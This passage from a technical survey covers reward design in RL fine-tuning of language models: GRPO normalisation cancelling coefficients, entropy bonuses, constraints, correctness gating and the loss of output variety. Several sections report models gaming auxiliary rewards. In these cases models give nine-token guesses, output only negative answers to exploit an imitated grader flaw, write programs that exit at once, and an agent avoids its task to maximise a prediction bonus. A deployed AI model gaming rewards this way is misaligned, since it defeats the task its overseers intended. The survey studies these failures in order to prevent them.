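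Jin and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives results averaged across five mathematics benchmarks, with accuracy averaged over 64 answers per question.

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Looser upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Looser lower limit | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| No limits | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
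| Adaptive bonus, target at starting entropy | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Only tokens with non-positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Less weight on positive advantages, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

The looser upper limit prevented the collapse and raised pass@64, but average accuracy fell slightly. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so differences of a point or less mean little. Loosening the lower limit lowers entropy, because it lets the update further reduce the probability of rare tokens with negative advantages.

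Looser clipping sets no target for entropy, so entropy can rise or fall. It rose during Jin and colleagues' training but still declined gradually during Zhang and colleagues' training. The clipping limit also has no effect on the first update from fresh data, because no probability has changed yet. Because looser clipping adds nothing to the reward, it doesn't penalise exploits, or provide a gradient when every answer in a group has the same score.

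### Entropy, accuracy and variety

Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy H and performance R with the formula R = −a·exp(H) + b. This suggests that a model gains performance as it loses entropy, and that its performance can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. Jin and colleagues found that performance can improve without this loss of entropy. When an adaptive bonus held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on competition problems kept rising and passed that of ordinary GRPO.

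More entropy does not reliably improve accuracy. Across Jin and colleagues' runs, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, 0.63 on instruction following and only 0.05 on the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition. Training without positive advantages gave the highest entropy and the lowest accuracy in their table. However, the more entropy collapsed, the more overconfident the models became in their wrong answers. Small entropy bonuses, with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002, reduced this overconfidence.

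Entropy was a better indicator of variety in these runs, where models with higher entropy gave more diverse responses. But varied answers can still be mostly wrong. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) tested a method that adds an entropy-based bonus to answers with positive advantages. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 99% of the equations across eight answers were distinct, compared with 44% under GRPO. Average accuracy fell from 20.9% before training to 5.3%, whereas GRPO raised it to 24.8%. Even the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight was lower, at 18.9% compared with 45.4% under GRPO. The method did no such damage to a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

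Token entropy also doesn't distinguish variety in wording from variety in reasoning. A model that chooses evenly between "so" and "therefore" at 100 places has a total entropy of 100 × log 2, or about 69 nats, even if every answer contains the same argument. A model that picks one of two proofs at random and then writes it out word for word has a total entropy of only 0.69 nats.

Hu and colleagues tried to encourage the second kind of variety. During training, they added a random seed number to the prompt for half the answers to each question. The objective rewarded entropy for the plain prompt, at half weight, and penalised it for the seeded prompts, so that different seeds could lead to different but confident lines of reasoning. Average accuracy on mathematics was 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points higher than with GRPO on three models and 0.2 points higher on a fourth.

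## Setting the weight: coefficients, normalisation and gating

An entropy coefficient that has no effect in one run can ruin another, as can the coefficients on KL penalties, length bonuses and format rewards. Practitioners set these coefficients in four main ways.

| Method | What the trainer measures | What the trainer adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Nothing | Nothing |
| Schedule | The number of steps so far | The coefficient, along a curve chosen in advance |
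| Controller | A quantity such as the KL divergence | The coefficient, to hold that quantity near a target |
| Constraint | The gap between a reward's average and a threshold | A learned multiplier on that reward |

All four methods rely on a smaller coefficient having a weaker effect, but under GRPO it often doesn't, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can cancel the coefficient.

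### Fixing, adjusting or learning the coefficient

The effect of a fixed coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards. A coefficient of 0.1 on a reward that runs from 0 to 10 counts as much as a coefficient of 1 on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) therefore rescaled its reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs. Even then, runs with the same KL coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare.

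To fix this, they measured the KL divergence during training and adjusted β to hold it near a target:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β (1 + 0.1 e)

Suppose the target is 8. A measured divergence of 8.4 raises β by 0.5%, and a divergence of 9.6 or more raises it by 2%, the most the clipping allows. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates. The adaptive entropy bonus described earlier works similarly, with entropy as the measured quantity.

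A controller that adjusts β slowly can let the policy drift too far before the penalty is strong enough to restrain it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. Its reward began to fall midway through training because the policy had moved so far from the starting model that the penalty dominated the reward. The trainer also still has to choose the controller's target, which, like choosing β, requires some measure of true quality.

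Schedules usually reduce an auxiliary reward's weight gradually to zero, on the theory that the reward helps early in training but later interferes with the main objective. The trainer has to guess in advance when the reward will stop helping.

With a constraint, the trainer specifies a result instead of a coefficient. In the set-up described in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), the trainer maximises one primary objective and sets a minimum level for each of the others. Training then uses the primary reward plus λ times the constrained reward r₂, and adjusts λ as it goes:

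λ_new = max( 0, λ + step size × (threshold − average r₂) )

The multiplier λ rises while the constrained reward is below its threshold and falls once the reward is above it. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) tested such a method on a dataset of answers that people had compared for safety and helpfulness. The method maximised a learned safety score while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.647. Helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, almost exactly the threshold, and safety rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The paper also shows that, as λ increases, the average constrained reward rises at a rate equal to that reward's variance among answers to the same prompt, divided by the KL coefficient. Changing λ therefore has little effect on a reward that hardly differs between those answers.

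Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to stop a policy from over-optimising a reward model. They combined several reward models, each a useful guide only up to a certain score, and used multipliers to keep each reward within its useful range.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single reward model. The first step was to train without a KL penalty and compare the proxy score with a more trusted evaluation, to find the threshold at which the two diverge. The second was to train the policy up to that threshold while keeping the KL divergence low. The multiplier on the reward can range from −1 to 1, so the reward can count against an answer once the policy has passed the threshold. The original method limited the multiplier with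 a smooth function, which kept it too high for too long after the policy had met the constraint, so the later paper clipped it instead.

Finding the thresholds requires a trusted measure of quality, and a threshold found for one reward model may not hold when the trainer adds another. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the reward models significantly affects the thresholds. They also devised a way to search for the thresholds during a single run, without preliminary runs.

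### How normalisation cancels the coefficient

Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt and all four are wrong. One of them earns a bonus of λ, for instance for being short, so the rewards are λ, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is λ/4 and the standard deviation is 0.433λ. The advantages are

(λ − λ/4) / 0.433λ = 1.73 for the answer with the bonus

(0 − λ/4) / 0.433λ = −0.58 for each of the others

The coefficient cancels out, so a bonus of 1 gives the same result as a bonus of 0.001, ignoring the tiny constant that trainers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. (Code that divides the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four, the convention behind the earlier figures for groups of eight, gives 1.50 and −0.50.) A single correct answer among three wrong ones would also get 1.73, so the policy is pushed towards a short wrong answer as hard as it would be towards the only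 correct one.

The coefficient matters when the primary reward also varies within the group. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1, another earns only a bonus of 0.1 and the other two earn nothing, their advantages are 1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65. The bonus makes only a small difference, as the trainer intended. But a hard prompt produces many groups with no correct answer, and in those groups the bonus alone determines the update.

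Adaptive coefficients have the same weakness if they multiply a reward that then passes through group normalisation. In a group of tied answers, halving λ has no effect on the update. Setting λ to zero removes the update, and making it negative reverses it. A KL penalty placed directly in the training objective, as in *DeepSeekMath*, avoids the problem because it is not normalised.

The same cancellation occurs when every answer is right. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a model on its own majority answers, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority and −1 for disagreeing. Answers that agreed could also gain or lose up to 0.05, depending on how the model's uncertainty varied across the answer. This cap ensures that a majority answer always outscores a minority one. But when all the answers agree, only the adjustment distinguishes their rewards,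 and normalisation amplifies it to full size. The amplification did no visible harm over two passes through 30 problems, and average accuracy on four benchmarks was about 2 percentage points higher than without the adjustment.

### The Dark Room experiments

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Yu Wang describes what happens when the policy can game the amplified bonus. The July 2026 study has 74 preregistered arms, meaning training conditions whose expected results Wang recorded beforehand. In most of them, Wang trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent had up to 50 steps to finish a task and received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure.

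Since success was rare at first, Wang added a reward for understanding the environment. At each step the agent predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The bonus was λ times the change in this score since the previous step. Over an episode the changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the total bonus can't exceed λ. This resembles potential-based bonuses, which leave the best policy unchanged. But the theorem that guarantees this doesn't apply here, because the score, which acts as the potential, depends on the policy's predictions.

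With λ = 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34% at step 25, then fell to zero by step 85. By the end, the agent's predictions were perfect and every episode ran to the step limit, because it had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Reducing λ to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

The code pooled every step of every attempt in a group, up to 200 values, before dividing by their standard deviation. The small bound on the total bonus therefore gave no protection, because individual steps still differed and the division magnified those differences. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without the division. The more the agent sought predictable situations, the less often it succeeded, so only the bonus mattered in more groups, which pushed the agent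 further towards predictable situations.

The next table compares ways of using the same prediction signal. Each figure is the average success rate over the last six checks during training, using the 4-billion-parameter model and one random seed.

| Use of the prediction signal | Normalisation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mean and standard deviation | 49.5% |
| Reward | Mean and standard deviation | 1.0% |
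| Reward, ignoring groups where every attempt failed | Mean and standard deviation | 39.6% |
| Reward | Mean only | 51.6% |
| None | Mean only | 52.6% |
| Auxiliary loss, true observations | Mean and standard deviation | 69.3% |
| Auxiliary loss, shuffled observations | Mean and standard deviation | 76.0% |
| Auxiliary loss, random words in the same format | Mean and standard deviation | 73.4% |

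Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation brought success back to the baseline, but the agent did just as well without the bonus. The change also had to come before the collapse. When Wang made it 70 steps after one run had collapsed, the agent never recovered. Fading the bonus slowly to zero still destroyed the agent's performance. When the bonus instead reached zero during the early period of improvement, success reached only 40%, still below the baseline.

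An auxiliary loss is a separate training step that directly raises the probability of a given text, here a description of the next observation, without changing the reward. Adding this loss appeared to help a lot, but shuffled descriptions and random words helped at least as much as true descriptions, averaging 66% against 61% over three seeds each. The gain must come from the extra updates rather than from anything the agent learned about its environment. The loss was less safe at 8 billion parameters, where two of three runs with true descriptions collapsed. Halving the loss's coefficient on one of those two seeds prevented the collapse. Lowering the coefficient can work because the loss does not pass through group normalisation.

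The collapse seems to require a bonus that both varies within groups and rewards something other than success. Amplification alone doesn't explain it. The same normalisation also amplified the 0.1 penalty for invalid actions in every baseline run without causing a collapse, probably because avoiding invalid actions doesn't compete with finishing the task. Random noise with the same variance as the bonus lowered success to 23% but did not lock the agent into total failure. The runs used a quarter of the usual training budget and many conditions had only one seed, so the smaller differences in the table mean little, but the fall to about 1% at every coefficient is far too large to be noise.

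### Normalising each reward separately

Normalising the total reward also loses information. Suppose two answers are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the first earns neither. The second gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group before adding them. An answer that earns both rewards then gets 1.41 and one that earns a single reward gets 0.71. Any coefficients multiply the normalised advantages:

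A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

A final step rescales these sums over the whole batch. The coefficient then affects the group of four wrong answers, because the short answer's advantage is 1.73w before this rescaling. It would cancel again only if the primary reward did not vary within any group in the batch. Some related methods, such as MO-GRPO, add the normalised advantages without coefficients, so any coefficient on the original rewards cancels in every group.

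Liu and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Separate normalisation raised accuracy from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and the rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. They then trained a reasoning model of similar size to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a very hard mathematics competition, GRPO reduced accuracy from 29.8% to 23.1%, while their method kept it at 29.4% and produced fewer overlong answers.

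They also tried removing the standard deviation from GRPO, the change that fixed Wang's agent. Tool-calling accuracy stayed about the same, but the model never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so differences in correctness outweighed the format signal. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the format reward in groups where every response has the same correctness reward. This helps if the small reward teaches something the task needs, but does harm if it teaches the agent to stay still.

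Other researchers have found less benefit from separate normalisation. A similar variant in Wang's study avoided collapse but ended below the baseline. Hu, Jing and colleagues (*CorrGRPO*, 2026) used seven rewards to train models of four sizes to write code. With separate normalisation, the average score over four benchmarks was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest.

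Their own method still subtracts the group mean from the total reward and changes only the denominator. In GRPO, the variance of the total is the sum of the variances and covariances of the individual rewards, so one reward on a large scale can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the sum. Replacing each covariance with a correlation, which does not depend on scale, removes this dominance. It also stops the coefficient λ from cancelling. In the group of four wrong answers, only the bonus varies, so the denominator is 1 and the advantages are 0.75λ and −0.25λ. The method's average was higher than GRPO's at all four sizes, by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

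### Why the easier reward takes over

A bonus can also take over in groups that contain correct answers. Li and colleagues, the source of the brevity example in the first section, explain such failures with a simple model. It has one prompt, a primary reward and an auxiliary reward that are each 0 or 1, and a policy that chooses among three actions. The policy can go for the easy bonus, attempt the task, or take a third action that earns nothing.

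| Action | Chance of primary reward | Chance of auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go for the bonus | η | 1 |
| Attempt the task | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |

The number η measures how compatible the rewards are, since it is the chance that an answer earns both. The number ρ measures how reliably an honest attempt succeeds otherwise. If training simply adds the rewards, going for the bonus earns 1 + η on average and attempting the task earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The difference is

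(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, going for the bonus earns 1.10 and attempting the task earns 1.01, even though going for the bonus is correct only 10% of the time and attempting the task is correct 91% of the time. Going for the bonus still earns more because a short answer always receives the bonus, while an honest attempt sometimes fails.

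Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same total if the two rewards are swapped. The rule must also give a higher total for earning one reward than for earning none, and earning the second must never lower the total. If η and ρ are below 1, the average GRPO update then moves all the probability to the bonus-seeking action, whatever the starting probabilities. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% probability of attempting the task and a 5% probability of seeking the bonus. The probability of attempting the task rises at first, but eventually the policy only seeks the bonus.

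The theorem leaves out clipping, KL penalties, sampling noise and what the model learns from other prompts. It also doesn't imply that every such outcome is hacking. If the trainer's true objective weights correctness by w_P and brevity by w_A, the outcome is worse than attempting the task only when ρw_P > w_A.

In this model, lowering the bonus coefficient λ makes attempting the task the better choice only if λ falls below ρ, because going for the bonus earns η + λ and attempting the task earns η + (1 − η)ρ + λη. A coefficient of 0.1 is therefore too high for any prompt on which honest attempts succeed less than 10% of the time. Normalisation makes this worse, since the coefficient cancels in groups without a correct answer.

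Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics with two bonuses. One was the earlier reward for answers under 200 tokens. The other rewarded negative final answers, to imitate a flaw in a grader, although only about 5% of the problems have negative solutions. The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is correct. In the last row, only correct answers receive the bonus.

| Training reward | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative |
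|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 bonus | 0.213 | 0.616 | 0.202 | 0.040 |
| Constraint with learned multiplier | 0.222 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.035 |
| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Bonus for correct answers only | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.453 | 0.494 |

The plain sum taught the 4-billion-parameter model to give nine-token guesses. A weight of 0.1 was safe for one combination of model and bonus but failed for the other three. On the smaller model, every run with a weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on the bonus for negative answers ended with almost all answers negative and only 2% to 3% correct, compared with 31% when training on correctness alone. Lower weights only delayed this collapse. The learned multiplier did no better, possibly because the coefficient it adapted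 often cancels.

The results were similar in programming. With a bonus for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, models trained on the plain sum wrote fast programs that were often wrong. With a bonus for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, the models wrote programs that exited immediately.

### Gating the bonus on correctness

The method in the last row of the table is called Trust-Anchored Gating. Its reward for one auxiliary term is

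reward = R_P (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where R_P is the primary reward and R_A the auxiliary one. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it is short, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short answer earns 1. In the two-action model, going for the bonus now earns η on average, while attempting the task earns η + (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ). Attempting the task is better for every λ as long as honest attempts sometimes succeed. Theorem 2 proves that the average GRPO update then converges to it from any starting point. A group of four wrong answers also gives no advantage to any of them, so normalisation has nothing to amplify.

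On the 4-billion-parameter model with the brevity bonus, gating shortened answers by 44% and lowered pass@4 by about 5 points compared with training on correctness alone. Correct answers that miss the bonus must still receive some reward. When Li and colleagues rewarded only answers that qualified for both rewards, training with the brevity bonus led to the same nine-token guesses as the plain sum, because a long correct answer received nothing.

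The trainer has to decide which reward will be the gate. The choice is usually obvious, but the paper proposes a test for when it isn't. The trainer trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measures how far each copy drifts from the starting model in KL divergence per token, and gates on the reward that produces the least drift. The reasoning is that exploits are rare in the starting model's outputs, so a policy that learns one has to move far from that model. In the mathematics experiments, training on a bonus alone moved the Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness, and the test always selected correctness as the gate.

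The direction of the divergence matters. When the divergence was measured on the starting model's outputs instead of the trained copy's, the brevity bonus on the larger model had lower drift than correctness (0.15 against 0.68), because the starting model almost never produces the exploit. Low drift also doesn't guarantee that a reward is aligned with the true objective, as the authors acknowledge. A reward that is the same for every answer would cause no drift and win the test, but it would be useless as a gate. The authors also acknowledge that the method requires one reward to be clearly primary.

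### Keeping the primary reward in charge

A strict gate treats all wrong answers alike. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, object that this discards useful differences among them. One failed attempt may, for instance, waste far fewer tool calls than another. Their alternative computes a primary and an auxiliary advantage separately. If the two agree in sign, it adds them. If they conflict, it shrinks the primary advantage without letting it change sign:

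A = A_P [ 1 − tanh( α|A_A| / |A_P| ) ]

Here α is the coefficient on the auxiliary advantage. If α = 1 and a wrong answer has a primary advantage of −0.5 and an auxiliary advantage of 1.5, adding them gives 1.0, which would make the wrong answer more likely. The formula gives −0.0025, so the auxiliary advantage can remove almost all of the penalty for being wrong but can't make the combined advantage positive. A final normalisation can shift all the values in a group, but it never moves an answer with a negative primary advantage above one with a positive primary advantage.

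They trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with a reward for staying within 8,000 tokens. Average accuracy was 53.4% before training, 51.0% with the summed rewards, 50.9% with separate normalisation and 59.9% with their method, which also kept the most answers within the limit. But the method's guarantee about signs doesn't cover groups in which every answer is wrong. All the primary advantages are then zero, so the rule passes on α times the auxiliary advantage, and the final normalisation within the group cancels α. A gameable bonus can therefore still act at full strength on the hardest prompts.

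Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) address these groups in *GDEPO*, which trains models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. When all the proofs in a group fail, the system samples again until one succeeds or it reaches a set number of rounds. In groups with few correct proofs, correctness alone then sets the sign of the advantage, and auxiliary rewards such as conciseness affect only its size. They report an 84% improvement on PutnamBench, the hardest of their three benchmarks, but this reflects the extra sampling and extra updates on hard problems as well as the rule about signs.

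### Length rewards for correct answers only

Gates are most often used for length, because long reasoning takes a lot of compute and a short answer is easy to produce. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 reward designs on Qwen3-1.7B. One subtracted a small amount for every token, whether or not the answer was correct. Under that design, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 86.8% at step 400 to 68.0% at step 1,200, and the average output shrank from 3,279 tokens to 561. By the paper's count, all eight runs that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one in six of those that rewarded only correct answers or used a simple cut-off.

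They also kept a brevity bonus for correct answers and varied the weight of a length term on wrong ones. Even a weight of 0.01 led to collapse. They attribute this to the term steadily favouring shorter wrong answers and to its effect exploding in groups where every answer is wrong. The steady pressure is plausible, but the effect can't literally explode, because no advantage in a group of 16 can reach 4, however similar the rewards are. The damage comes from tiny differences in length receiving advantages of ordinary size. As printed, the formula for this experiment also gives longer wrong answers more reward, which contradicts the explanation. The run with a plain per-token penalty is therefore better evidence.

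They argue that simple cut-offs are immune, because shortening an answer slightly usually changes nothing. Li and colleagues' results contradict this, since their 200-token bonus was a cut-off and caused collapse in both models. A generous limit may be safer than a tight one, but it can still distort training if wrong answers earn the reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a 4,000-token limit, the models maximised the length reward within about 100 steps while correctness dropped.

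Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With separate normalisation, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. With this gate, lowering the weight on length steadily relaxed the limit, whereas without it, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

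Restricting a bonus for short answers to correct ones does not always prevent collapse. Lee and colleagues ran one such reward with two random seeds. The first run ended with 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens per answer, while the second collapsed to 59.6% and 591 tokens. Normalisation may explain the collapse. When every answer to an easy prompt is correct, their rewards differ only by length, so normalisation brings the push towards shorter answers to full strength whatever its coefficient. If the model then also shortens its answers to harder problems, its accuracy falls.

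Their remedy adjusts the coefficient according to accuracy. The coefficient starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at each adjustment, unless average accuracy has dropped by at least 2 percentage points over 100 steps, in which case it shrinks by 5%. They also measure length against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers. After training, the model used 62% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 88.8% before. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Adjusting the coefficient can't weaken the pressure to shorten answers in groups where every answer is correct, because the coefficient cancels out there. The moving budget or chance may therefore account for some of the stability.

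### The cost of a gate when success is rare

A gated bonus provides no signal until the policy has succeeded at least once. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Every answer in those groups earns zero, so a bonus meant to help the model through this early stage has no effect in them. The search agent's correctness factor, described earlier, has the same drawback.

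Sampling again, as Yan and colleagues do, helps only somewhat, because three rounds of eight answers would still leave 79% of such prompts without a success. Theorem 2 doesn't remove the problem either, because it guarantees convergence only if success is possible and doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

A bonus for a required step doesn't need the same gate as a bonus for a property that a wrong answer can easily have. *CorrGRPO* makes this distinction in its code-writing rewards. A program receives a larger reward for compiling than for valid syntax alone, and a larger one still for running without errors, even if it fails its tests. It gets the speed reward only if it passes them all. The model can therefore learn to write code that runs before it has solved any problems, and it gains nothing from making an incorrect program faster.

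## Why training makes outputs more alike

A gated bonus, one given only to correct answers, still favours some correct answers over others. If a problem has a short proof and a long one, a gated bonus for brevity gives the short proof a higher reward, and training makes the long one rarer. This is one form of narrowing, a loss of variety in the trained model's outputs, even among equally good ones.

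Training can make outputs more alike for two reasons. The objective may have a narrow optimum, so that even perfect training would produce a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Or training may lose good answers even though the objective would allow the model to keep them.

### The optimum as a ratio between two answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked whether the objective with a KL penalty has a varied optimum at all. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results. Dividing one answer's probability by another's cancels the rescaling:

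log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

The first term on the right is y₁'s lead in the starting model, and the second is its lead in reward, divided by β.

With a weak penalty, a small difference in reward becomes an enormous difference in probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With a penalty weight of β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the optimal policy makes the answer with the higher reward e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so the optimal policy can put almost all its probability on one answer even where people would see no difference in quality.

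If the rewards are exactly equal, the second term is zero and only the starting ratio remains, as with A and B in the four-answer example. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, but it is not a loss of variety compared with the starting model.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses the case where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. With a KL penalty, the optimum approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers as the penalty's weight, β, goes to zero. In that limit, perfect training would remove the wrong answers and preserve the relative probabilities of the correct ones.

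### How a bonus breaks the tie

An auxiliary reward upsets this balance if only some good answers earn it. In the next table, two answers are equally good, but one earns a bonus of 0.1. The table shows that answer's share of their combined probability at the optimum.

| β | Equally likely at the start | Bonus answer started five times likelier | Bonus answer started five times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
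| 0.1 | 73% | 93% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 97% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 99.999% | 99.98% |

If two answers start out equally likely, the split between them is 73:27 at β = 0.1, 88:12 at β = 0.05 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. Weakening the penalty can therefore turn a bonus that hardly matters into one that almost eliminates a good answer.

The last column shows that a bonus can also increase variety if it happens to favour the rarer answer and is the right size. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.16 would make the two answers equally likely. But a reward for brevity or a house style favours the same kind of answer on every prompt, whether that kind was originally rare or common.

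Gating does not prevent this. Under the gated reward described earlier, with λ = 1, a correct short answer earns 1 and a correct long one earns 0.5. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the short answer's probability relative to the long one's by about 150. Group normalisation can strengthen the effect further because it cancels the bonus's coefficient when every answer is correct. If half of those answers earn the bonus, a KL penalty outside the normalisation has to counteract a reward gap of 2 instead of 0.1.

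Grading errors can also break ties. If a checker wrongly rejects one good answer 10% of the time and never rejects another, their average rewards differ by 0.1, and the optimum is the same as if the second answer had a bonus.

A trainer can limit the loss of diversity by keeping the penalty weight β no smaller than the task requires. By Dymetman's formula for 0/1 rewards, a model that starts at 10% correct reaches 90% at the optimum with β = 0.23, and 99% with β = 0.15. At β = 0.15, a bonus of 0.1 for one of two equally likely answers makes it only about twice as likely as the other. In practice, trainers often use a much weaker penalty, partly because a strong one slows learning.

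### What each kind of term does to variety

To predict a term's effect, a trainer can ask whether it pays equally good answers equally.

| Term | Effect at the optimum on two equally good answers |
|---|---|
| Reward for format, style, length or grounding | Favours the answer that earns more of it |
| KL penalty | Keeps their starting ratio |
| Entropy bonus | Makes them equally likely |
| KL penalty plus entropy bonus | Moves their starting ratio towards even |
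| Potential-based bonus | None |

A format reward reduces variety only a little if every good answer can easily fit the format. Asking for the final result in a box allows any method of reaching it, but asking for three short paragraphs rules out many good answers. A grounding reward based on shared wording favours answers that copy their sources over those that paraphrase them.

The KL penalty preserves a narrow spread in the reference model as faithfully as a wide one, so a trainer may want to add an entropy bonus to widen it. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a KL penalty with coefficient β combined with an entropy bonus with coefficient η:

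π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( R(y)/(β+η) )

The exponent flattens the reference model's preferences. In the earlier example of four answers, setting both coefficients to 0.1 reduces A's lead over the equally good B from 5:1 to about 2.2:1. It also raises the probability of the exploit D to 45%, from 9% under a KL penalty of 0.2 alone, because D was rare in the reference model and the exponent reduces that disadvantage too.

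### Why "mode-seeking" explains little

Many researchers attribute the narrowing of outputs to the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, D(π ‖ p), is commonly described as mode-seeking, meaning it settles on one peak of the target distribution p, and forward KL, D(p ‖ π), as mass-covering, meaning it spreads over all the peaks. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame GRPO's loss of variety on reverse KL and propose an approximation to forward KL instead.

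These reputations come from cases where the fitted distribution is too simple to match the target. A single bell curve can't match two separate peaks, so minimising the reverse divergence places it on one of them, while minimising the forward divergence stretches it across both. A distribution flexible enough to match both peaks exactly will do so under either divergence, because both are zero only when the match is exact.

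Training with the usual KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence from π*, the optimum given above. A policy that can match π* will therefore have as many peaks as π* has, so its diversity depends on the shape of π*. *Beyond Mode Collapse* leads to the same conclusion. It treats GRPO as the limit of training with an entropy bonus as the bonus goes to zero. In that limit, the target shrinks to the highest-reward answer, so it is narrow whichever divergence the trainer uses.

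Reversing the penalty itself, so that it measures D(π_ref ‖ π), gives a different target:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded answers again keep their starting probability ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward divergence from any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition does not apply. The ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes the penalty as determining both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

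The direction of the penalty still matters when rewards differ. When one of two equally likely answers earns a bonus of 0.1, the reversed penalty splits probability between them 71:29 at β = 0.1, 81:19 at β = 0.05 and 95:5 at β = 0.01. The usual penalty gives 22,000:1 at β = 0.01. The reversed penalty therefore keeps more variety when a small bonus separates good answers, but, as described earlier, it protects less well against rare exploits.

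### When the policy cannot match the target

The mode-seeking intuition matters again if the policy can't represent π*. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained policy chooses its third token based only on the second, so it can't directly match the third token to the first or reproduce the starting model's mix of correct sequences.

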